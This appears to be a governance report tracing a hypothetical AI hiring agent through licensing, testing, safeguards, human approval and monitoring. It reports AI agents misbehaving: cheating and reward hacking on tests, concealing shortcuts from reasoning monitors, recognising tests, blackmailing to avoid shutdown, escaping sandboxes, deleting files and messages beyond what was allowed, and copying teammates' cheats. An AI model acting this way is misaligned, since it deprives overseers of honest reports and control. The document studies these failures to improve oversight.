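Documentation gets worse as people adapt and share each other's models. On Hugging Face, anyone can download a model, modify it and upload the result with a new model card and licence label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these adaptations across 1.86 million models. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" ones, which require later copies to keep the same terms. These changes often violated the original licence.

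Restrictive licence clauses also get lost when someone builds a model into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project built a model into an application, it dropped such clauses by releasing its work under permissive terms.

Many of these models and projects are experiments that no business will use, so the figures do not show how often commercial products have the same fault. The fault can still put a business at risk. Suppose a laboratory's licence forbids using its model to make employment decisions. A hobbyist adapts the model and uploads it under a permissive licence, and the hiring vendor builds on the hobbyist's copy. The vendor is now breaking terms it has never read, and it has not seen the laboratory's warning that the model is unsuitable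 for hiring. A vendor can avoid this by tracing the copy back to the original model and reading its licence and card. Test results on the original card may no longer hold for the copy, because adapting a model can change its behaviour.

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to pass on documentation, but a buyer that relies only on documents will still know little about how a model behaves.

### How much the choice of model matters

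Test results differ widely between models that companies might consider for the same job. In December 2026, the American AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without properly doing the job, or violating a limit the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

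| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a weak guide to how often a model cheats. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If those results carried over to its own tasks, a vendor that switched between Google models could raise or lower its agent's cheating rate by a factor of nearly eight. Transparency doesn't predict good behaviour either. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheated least, were only in the middle group for transparency.

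Small differences between models in the table could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. But the ranking depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For a hiring agent that reads documents written by strangers, that test may matter more than the one for cheating.

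Counting how often agents cheat on tests is also difficult. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or other language models to spot cheating, and both can be wrong. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible, since NIST has documented agents passing tests by finding information they were not meant to have, but it also prevents buyers from checking whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

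Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It funds its public tests itself and has published a conflict-of-interest policy, according to IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026). However, it also tests models privately for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own models. One of Nvidia's models did very badly on prompt injection, so the partnership does not seem to have led to a flattering result for Nvidia. A buyer can still ask how much of a tester's income comes from the companies it ranks. Transluce, a non-profit tester, publishes such figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which states that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees.

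In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's and the models included an older one, GPT-5.4, so these results do not contradict Gray Swan's low scores for the newest models. But they are a reason not to assume that the 0.8% figure would hold for other tasks.

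### Buying a system instead of building one

An organisation that buys a finished product makes all these decisions at once, usually through procurement staff who are not AI specialists. They have the most bargaining power before they sign the contract. Some evidence suggests that model developers tell business customers more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about data, computing and other inputs. Four companies are too few to prove that customers' demands caused the difference, and IBM's score of 95 raises their average.

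Vendors will refuse some requests, sometimes in good faith. For example, a vendor that builds on a laboratory's model cannot describe training data that the laboratory keeps secret. The buyer should therefore decide in advance what it would accept instead.

| What to ask for | Likely reason for refusing | What to accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| The name and version of the underlying model, and notice before it changes | Trade secret | Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement |
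| Sources of the training data | The laboratory has not told the vendor | The laboratory's published summary, plus a full account of any data the vendor added |
| Error rates for different groups of people | The vendor has no demographic data | Results from paired, invented applications |
| Permission to test the product | Security, or protection of trade secrets | Testing by an independent firm that keeps the details confidential |
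| Past failures at other customers | Customer confidentiality | A list with the names removed |

A buyer should insist most on the first row, because without the model's name and version they cannot look up its licence, its model card or anyone else's tests of it. A trial on the employer's own past applications is more useful than most documents, provided the employer has the right to use them this way and someone reads a sample of the rejections.

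A large vendor may offer a small employer only its standard terms. The employer can choose a different vendor, join other buyers in asking the same questions, or limit what it lets the product decide. Some AI does not go through procurement because a supplier adds it to software the organisation already uses. Someone then has to treat the update as a new purchase and ask what the feature is for before switching it on.

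### Signs that this stage went badly

A reviewer who arrives later can often tell from the files and a few conversations:

- The statement of purpose describes the technology ("AI-powered candidate ranking") and leaves out the decision that depends on it.
- Nobody can name a use that the team considered and ruled out.
- The system predicts a stand-in, such as past hiring decisions, and nobody has compared it with what the organisation really wants.
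- The labelling instructions never changed after the work began, and the file contains no questions from the labellers.
- A bias test compares groups without explaining how the tester knew who belonged to which.
- The licence on the vendor's copy of the model is looser than the licence on the original.
- Every test result comes from the company selling the model, or concerns an earlier version.
- The buyer signed first and asked for the documentation afterwards.

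## Training and testing the model

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by scoring it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader scores only what it checks for, so if a model can pass a coding task by editing the test that checks its code, training will make that shortcut more common. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it is a likely source of the cheating that Gray Swan counts in finished models.

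### How a penalty can hide a problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model is about to take a shortcut, this reasoning often mentions it, and developers may want to penalise such remarks. Google accidentally did this in a small training run that was not part of any production model, where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the results.

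Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A team that judged the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

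The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned them about as often at the end as at the start. The likely explanation is that a model can avoid the penalty and still earn the shortcut's points by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This is one comparison at one company, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

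*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A better fix is to change the task or the grader so that the shortcut stops earning points, though this takes longer because someone has to figure out how the shortcut works.

A hidden problem can also mislead companies further down the chain. Suppose the laboratory in the hiring example notices its model writing "career gap, possibly children" when it assesses candidates, and penalises the phrase during training. The model still marks the same people down but now writes "less recent experience". The vendor reads the agent's reasoning to check for bias and finds nothing wrong, and neither company knows that the penalty removed the evidence the vendor was relying on.

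Leaving the reasoning alone keeps that evidence, but future models may provide less of it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based partly on its own pre-release tests of models. Lindsey's team is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

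### When good behaviour does not carry over

Even a mitigation that really changes a model's behaviour may do so only in situations similar to those used in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier research, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

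The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. This improved its test score but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour. They then trained it to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, instead of placing the model in the dilemmas itself. This cut misbehaviour on the original test to about zero with a twenty-eighth of the training text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

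That is encouraging, but the experiments used older Claude models. Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends) often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out in practice.

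A good test score is weak evidence if the developer trained the model on cases that resemble the test. The laboratory might train its model to answer questions about fair hiring, then test it with similar questions and get excellent results. But the vendor's agent ranks 400 applications rather than answering questions, and the laboratory's score may be a poor guide to how it does that. A vendor can ask the laboratory whether it kept any tests entirely separate from training, and how much those tests differed from the training cases.

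### Why passing a test says little about reliability

Developers usually report how often a model answers questions correctly, but a company that depends on the model also needs to know whether it will answer the same question correctly every time. A test that asks each question only once doesn't measure this. Suppose two models each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails on the same five, so if testers asked every question ten times, it would still get 95 right every time. The second has a 5% chance of failing on each try at any question, so it would get only about 60 right all ten times (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

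Faults that come and go are harder to manage than constant ones. A vendor that finds its agent always misreads dates in one format can convert the dates first. If the agent misreads them one time in 30, the vendor may test it, see it work and release it.

Small error rates also add up in long tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). An agent that checks its own work could do better.

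Even if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If a vendor's customers process 100,000 applications a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 failures a month. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real applications, which the laboratory has no way to check.

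Tests of what models can do are also hard to keep up to date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", or how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has found that these horizons double within months, so a test that takes a year to build could be too easy by the time it is ready. Tests with longer tasks also cost more to build, since someone has to time skilled people doing them. Buyers also need to know that a model fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon.

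Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models recognising tests has become more common and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in use.

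Poor testing can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. A model may fail to plan a cyberattack because it cannot, or because the testers gave it bad instructions and too little time. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' published policies commonly state an intention not to underestimate a model's abilities. Avoiding underestimates is hard. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities.

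### Nobody can test the whole system

A thorough test of the hiring agent would require access to the model's inner workings, the vendor's instructions and the employer's real applications, but no organisation in the chain has all three.

| Tester | What it can examine | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The model's training, internal activity and behaviour without safeguards | Real applications, and knowledge of how employers use the ranking |
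| Vendor | Its own instructions and the finished agent | The training data and the model's internal activity |
| Employer | Real applications and the decisions that follow | The vendor's instructions and direct access to the model |
| Outside tester | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The power to insist on more |

The laboratory could ask the employer for real applications, but applicants sent their CVs only to the employer, which may have no right to pass them on. The laboratory also has reasons to limit testers' access to its models, because testers sometimes need a model with its safeguards turned down, and such a model can do damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case in which models being tested for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

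A vendor can narrow the gap without anyone handing over personal data or model secrets. It could write a few hundred invented job applications, including pairs that differ only in a career break, and ask the laboratory to run them on each new version of the model before switching customers to it. The laboratory would learn what the model does in a realistic use, and the vendor would get some warning of changes. A small vendor may not have the bargaining power to get this, but it can run the applications itself if the laboratory keeps the old version available long enough to compare the two.

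Outside testers can bring skills and independence that a developer's own staff lack, but they depend on the developer for access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the scope of the work, secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

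These are the right subjects to settle in advance, because an assessor that can examine only what the company suggests, or that needs permission to publish a bad result, adds little to the company's own testing. Anyone reading an outside assessment should look for its terms as well as its findings: which version the assessors saw, for how long, what the developer refused them, and whether the developer could change the text.

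Everyone who tests a model can test only what time allows. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it find a good balance. Automation lets a company run known tests faster, but it helps less with devising new ones, which is much of the reason to involve outside testers.

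### Reviews between stages

A developer can require a model to pass tests before it advances to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a system in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to outside users.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access during the research stage and has teams of models try to break out of their isolated environment. Before employees can use a model with access to the internet and the company's own systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and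 their protections against misuse.

Reviewing a model before employees use it covers the period of internal use that a single review at release would miss. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing and involved no customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal duties in California and the EU, applies its risk assessment to models released externally, but only in some cases to models used internally.

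A safety review is only useful if it can delay or stop work on a model, and there is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews can do so. EconoTimes reports that the company delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of the OpenAI board's safety committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had often asked for more data before a final review.

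The developer still decides whether to release a model. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since overhauled, a group of internal leaders recommended safeguards, senior leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. This gave senior leadership the power to release a model against advice, so outsiders should ask whether it has ever done so and who would find out.

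Review standards can also go out of date. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework in December 2023. By 2026 the company considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports. A model could have met every requirement in the old framework and still posed a risk that OpenAI had not planned for.

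### What a safety case can establish

A safety case gives reviewers a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The developer starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. If reviewers received only test results, they would have to work out for themselves what the results show overall. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments.

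Anthropic's pilot report is laid out in much this way. Among other things, it claims that the model is weak at deception on complex tasks, based on sabotage tests, and that it has no consistent dangerous goals, based on an audit of its behaviour. Anthropic also considers whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence for either claim. The report then goes through specific ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe.

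With this layout, a reader can see which claims depend on which evidence. Suppose a later study finds that the model recognises audits and behaves better during them. The claim about goals then loses much of its support, but the claim about deception may survive, since it rests partly on tests of what the model can do. With a plain list of scores, the reader would have to guess how much the finding mattered.

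In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. This would catch problems earlier than a review at release. OpenAI also called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft, whereas evidence about one AI model may not apply to its successor.

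A good review can establish who examined what evidence about one version of a model, and that known dangers stayed below a stated limit in the tests. It also gives someone a chance to say no, and leaves a record that others can check after an accident. It cannot rule out a failure that nobody thought to test for. A well-written safety case can make such failures easier to miss, because the company that writes it wants to release the model, and a long argument may discourage reviewers from looking for what it omits. One remedy is to pay a separate team, with the same access to the evidence, to argue the opposite case.

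The topics a safety review covers also matter to companies downstream. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are sensible priorities for a laboratory, but a model could pass every one of these assessments and still mark down job applicants who took time off to care for a parent. If a vendor tells an employer that the underlying model "passed a safety review", the employer learns almost nothing about whether the model treats applicants fairly.

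The vendor should therefore ask what the review covered, which version and settings it applied to, and what changes would make the laboratory repeat it. A new tool could be one such change. If the laboratory tested a model that only ranked applications, and the vendor then lets the agent send rejection emails without a recruiter's approval, the tests no longer cover the product. The laboratory will not know about the change unless the vendor reports it.

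## Building safeguards into a product

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has limited power to change the model, so most of its safeguards are placed around it. These control which tools the agent can use, which steps it must follow and when it has to stop and ask. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM about how they choose such safeguards. The developers came from different product teams, most often in customer support, IT and corporate services, and all had worked on the risks of an agent with human users.

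### What the developers noticed and what they ranked first

Each developer first chose three areas of concern from a list of eight that included privacy, accountability and fairness. The interviewers then asked each developer about their team's recent discussions of risk.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
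| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| The agent breaking its own rules | 8 |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear accountability for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use | 3 |

Each developer also ranked five risks, drawn at random from those the developer had called relevant. Leaks came first for 13 of the 35, and no other risk came first for more than four. The random draw understates the worry about leaks, because only 16 developers had a leak among their five risks.

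Fairness got much less attention. Two of the 35 chose it as an area of concern, and both ranked discriminatory actions last of their five risks. Discrimination may be a smaller danger in an IT help desk than in hiring, but a team that moved from help desks to hiring could easily keep its old priorities.

When explaining their rankings, 14 developers mentioned how well the agent does its task, 13 mentioned whether people would use it, 12 mentioned failures after release and 11 mentioned regulation. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers judge a risk largely by its threat to the product's success. This fits the result on leaks, since clients complain about them.

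### What held them back

The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 developers raised. Safeguards add code to systems that are already complicated, and someone has to keep updating the safeguards as attackers find new methods. Twelve said safeguards made the agent perform worse, ten said they competed with business priorities, and nine said there was too little time.

Fifteen developers described risks that were in components they did not own or that they regarded as someone else's job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw. Fixing the flaw was "not a priority" for the team that built the tool, so the agent's developers had to work around it. Both teams worked for IBM, where a shared manager could in principle have settled the matter. A vendor with the same problem in another company's tool can use only its contract and bargaining power to get the flaw fixed.

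All 35 developers worked for IBM, which has an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Developers at other companies may well notice less.

### What each control costs

Each developer then drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk they had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left stop a cause from leading to the risk, and controls on the right limit the damage. For the hiring agent, the risk might be rejecting a qualified applicant because of a career gap. Hiding employment dates from the agent would be a control on the left, and having a recruiter read rejected applications before any emails go out would be a control on the right.

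The table applies six of the developers' controls to the hiring agent.

| Control | Developers who described it (of 35) | In the hiring agent | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 7 | A recruiter approves each rejection | Recruiters spend time on every case |
| Narrower tools | 8 | The agent reads applications but cannot search the web | It cannot look up an unfamiliar qualification |
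| Fixed workflows and outputs | 15 | Every application goes through the same checks in the same order | It handles unusual careers badly |
| Access limits | 9 | The agent sees only the vacancies its recruiter can see | It cannot suggest a better-suited job elsewhere in the company |
| Validation | 14 | A second model compares the ranking with the applications | More computing, delay and false alarms |
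| Reversible actions | No separate count | Rejections wait two days before the system sends them | Slower replies, and no help once the email has gone |

The central tension in the study is that companies build agents to handle unplanned situations, but make them safer by limiting them to planned ones. One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. Another had replaced a keyword search with an agent to make the product more adaptable, but was now running that agent as a "predefined workflow".

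Companies other than IBM make similar choices. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found fixed workflows in 16 of 20 case studies, and 68% of the deployed agents in its survey ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Models have improved a lot since then, so developers may now allow longer runs.

The trade-off is worse for some controls than for others. A fixed workflow sacrifices almost nothing if the work is always the same, though in that case the company may not have needed an agent. Clearly defined tools can improve performance, because the agent has fewer ambiguous options. The choice is hardest for actions that need judgement and cannot be undone. A reasonable compromise for the hiring vendor is to let the agent read and compare applications freely, but give it no means of sending a rejection.

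A limit enforced by the software is also more reliable than an instruction to the agent. Many developers write their agent's rules into its prompt, and one admitted that such constraints "are not really constraints". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. It could not have done this if it had lacked permission to delete messages.

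Validation has a similar weakness when the validator is a language model. Seventeen of the IBM developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often for this reason. A second model can catch many mistakes, but it is likely to miss some of the same ones if it shares the first model's blind spots. Ordinary software is the better choice where it can do the check, such as confirming that every applicant appears in the ranking exactly once.

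### How errors build up, and what a checkpoint changes

These controls matter more in long tasks because small error rates compound. Over 20 independent steps, an agent that is 98% reliable at each step succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 82% of the time.

If a recruiter reviews the work at a checkpoint after step 10 and corrects every error, only the last ten steps can spoil the result, so the 98% agent succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). This one perfect check raises the success rate about as much as halving the error rate at every step would. If the recruiter catches only 60% of the faulty first halves, the success rate is about 76%, and if she approves everything without looking, it stays at 67%.

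A checkpoint also saves work. If the agent goes wrong at step 3 and nobody notices until the end, it has to redo 18 steps, but a check after step 10 reduces this to eight. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise the total time people spend checking, finding the mistake and waiting for the agent to redo its work. They tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. The method assumes that a person can recognise a wrong result, which is much harder for a ranking of applicants than for a shopping basket. It also minimises time rather than harm, so a vendor should still put a check before any step that cannot be undone.

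The independence assumption fails in several ways. The most obvious is that later steps reuse the results of earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents whose early mistakes persist in tables, notes and plans, producing output that is consistent but wrong. If the hiring agent leaves part-time jobs out of its table of work experience, every later comparison will be unfair to the applicants who held those jobs.

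Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple addition task and inserted varying numbers of errors into their history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at later steps. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

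Reasoning models can still become less accurate as tasks get longer. In four experiments on two reasoning models, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that the models did the same opening steps less accurately when those steps belonged to a longer task. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. A vendor that measures 98% accuracy on a short test may therefore see lower accuracy on the same step in the finished product.

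Other evidence seems to point the opposite way, but it is inconclusive. The 67% figure assumes that agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, as the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested. Ord withdrew this idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls. But Zhao shows that the success curves behind that analysis cannot establish whether the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

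Suppose the agent completes each step correctly 99.5% of the time on half of an employer's vacancies, the easy ones, and 96.5% of the time on the other half, the hard ones. The average is 98%. Over 60 steps, a constant 98% would give a success rate of 30%, but the mixture gives 43%. Most of the runs that get past the early steps are easy ones, so the failure rate per step appears to fall even though it is constant for each vacancy. The employer would do better to focus its recruiters' checks on the hard vacancies than to spread them evenly.

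Failures may also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models profited in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The multiplication therefore shows why small error rates matter, but a vendor has to test complete runs to find out how often its agent succeeds.

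### Risks that arise between the parts

Components that pass every test can still be dangerous together. One IBM developer's agent could use a sales database and Google Search. Each tool was acceptable by itself, but the agent could leak confidential sales data by putting it into a search query, so the team blocked the combination.

Agents can also change one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to rig their code to pass and to report the task if it was impossible. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on the same OpenAI model, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

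When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did. A vendor that tested each agent separately would have missed this increase.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it still went on to cheat. This may be because the record still showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% did if it showed that the system had accepted it.

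The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. But the results show that a model's behaviour alone can be a very poor predictor of its behaviour in a team.

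In the hiring product, one agent might check qualifications, a second summarise work histories and a third rank the applicants. If the software accepts any application marked "qualification checked", an agent can add the mark without checking, and the others can see that this works. The vendor could compare a sample of the marks with the real certificates, using a check the agents cannot see. It could also start each vacancy with new agents. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen cheating succeed cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

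### When human approval is a real safeguard

Governance frameworks, including Singapore's framework for AI agents, call for meaningful human control, and adding an approval button is the easiest way to claim to provide it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' requests for permission. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

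Salerno and colleagues also cite evidence that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Yan's experiment is more informative because it included actions that people had reason to refuse. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

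People who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of those seven actions. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, but without it the figure is still 32%. About a third of these people let the assistant read private messages, after at most 18 requests, which is too few to tire them.

Letting people set rules in advance did no better. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Participants said they felt in control under every design, so a vendor cannot treat users' confidence as evidence that its approval step works.

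Reviewers have less time for each request as the number of requests grows. A recruiter with an hour a day to check rejections can spend three minutes on each if there are 20, but only nine seconds if there are 400. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Amazon's agent platform lets reviewers change a proposed action instead of just accepting or refusing it. Software that chooses which actions to send for review may miss some that matter, so someone should also review a random sample of the actions it doesn't send.

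Reviewers need to know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear, and in 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. A recruiter who sees only "Reject candidate 212? Score: 41" has a similar problem. She needs to see the application and the agent's reasons, and to have a way to record her disagreement.

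Without these things, approval mainly affects who gets blamed. One IBM developer said that if an agent works badly, "the office worker is to blame", while another thought no employee should lose their job over an agent's mistake. When a recruiter clicks to approve, the vendor and the employer get a record that a person agreed, which makes it easier to blame the recruiter.

An employer can test whether its approval step works by adding invented applications with obvious mistakes in their rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors this way, and also keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from approving the output. A recruiter with a weekly target for filled vacancies has a reason to keep approving rankings. The vendor can build the test into its product, but only the employer can change the target.

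## Watching the system after release

A recruiter who checks a ranking can catch a bad decision about one applicant. Other faults become visible only across hundreds of decisions, or appear months after release because the applicants, the recruiters or the model have changed. Somebody has to watch for these faults, but the organisation best placed to notice one often cannot fix it.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that the team at NIST held in spring 2025 with more than 200 people from companies, universities and US government agencies. The team collected difficulties but did not measure how common each one is. Some of the participants' questions were very basic, such as "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

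### Who has the data and who can act

Suppose the laboratory in the hiring chain hosts the model on its own computers and the vendor runs the agent as an online service. The table lists the monitoring tasks in order.

| Task | Who has the data | Who can act | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Each company has part of the record | Each controls its own logs | Nobody can see a whole decision |
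| Detect change | The vendor sees many employers' rankings, and the employer sees whom it hires | Either can raise an alarm | Only the laboratory knows every change to the model |
| Receive complaints | Applicants and the employer | The employer can reconsider | The vendor may never hear of the complaint |
| Diagnose | All three companies | The vendor can rerun the agent, and the laboratory can examine the model | The employer must answer the complaint but can do neither |
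| Fix or stop | Whoever diagnosed the fault | The laboratory changes the model, the vendor changes the agent, the employer stops using it | The company that finds the cause may not control it |
| Tell others | Whoever found the fault | The vendor can reach its customers, and the laboratory can reach its vendors | An employer cannot warn other employers it doesn't know about |
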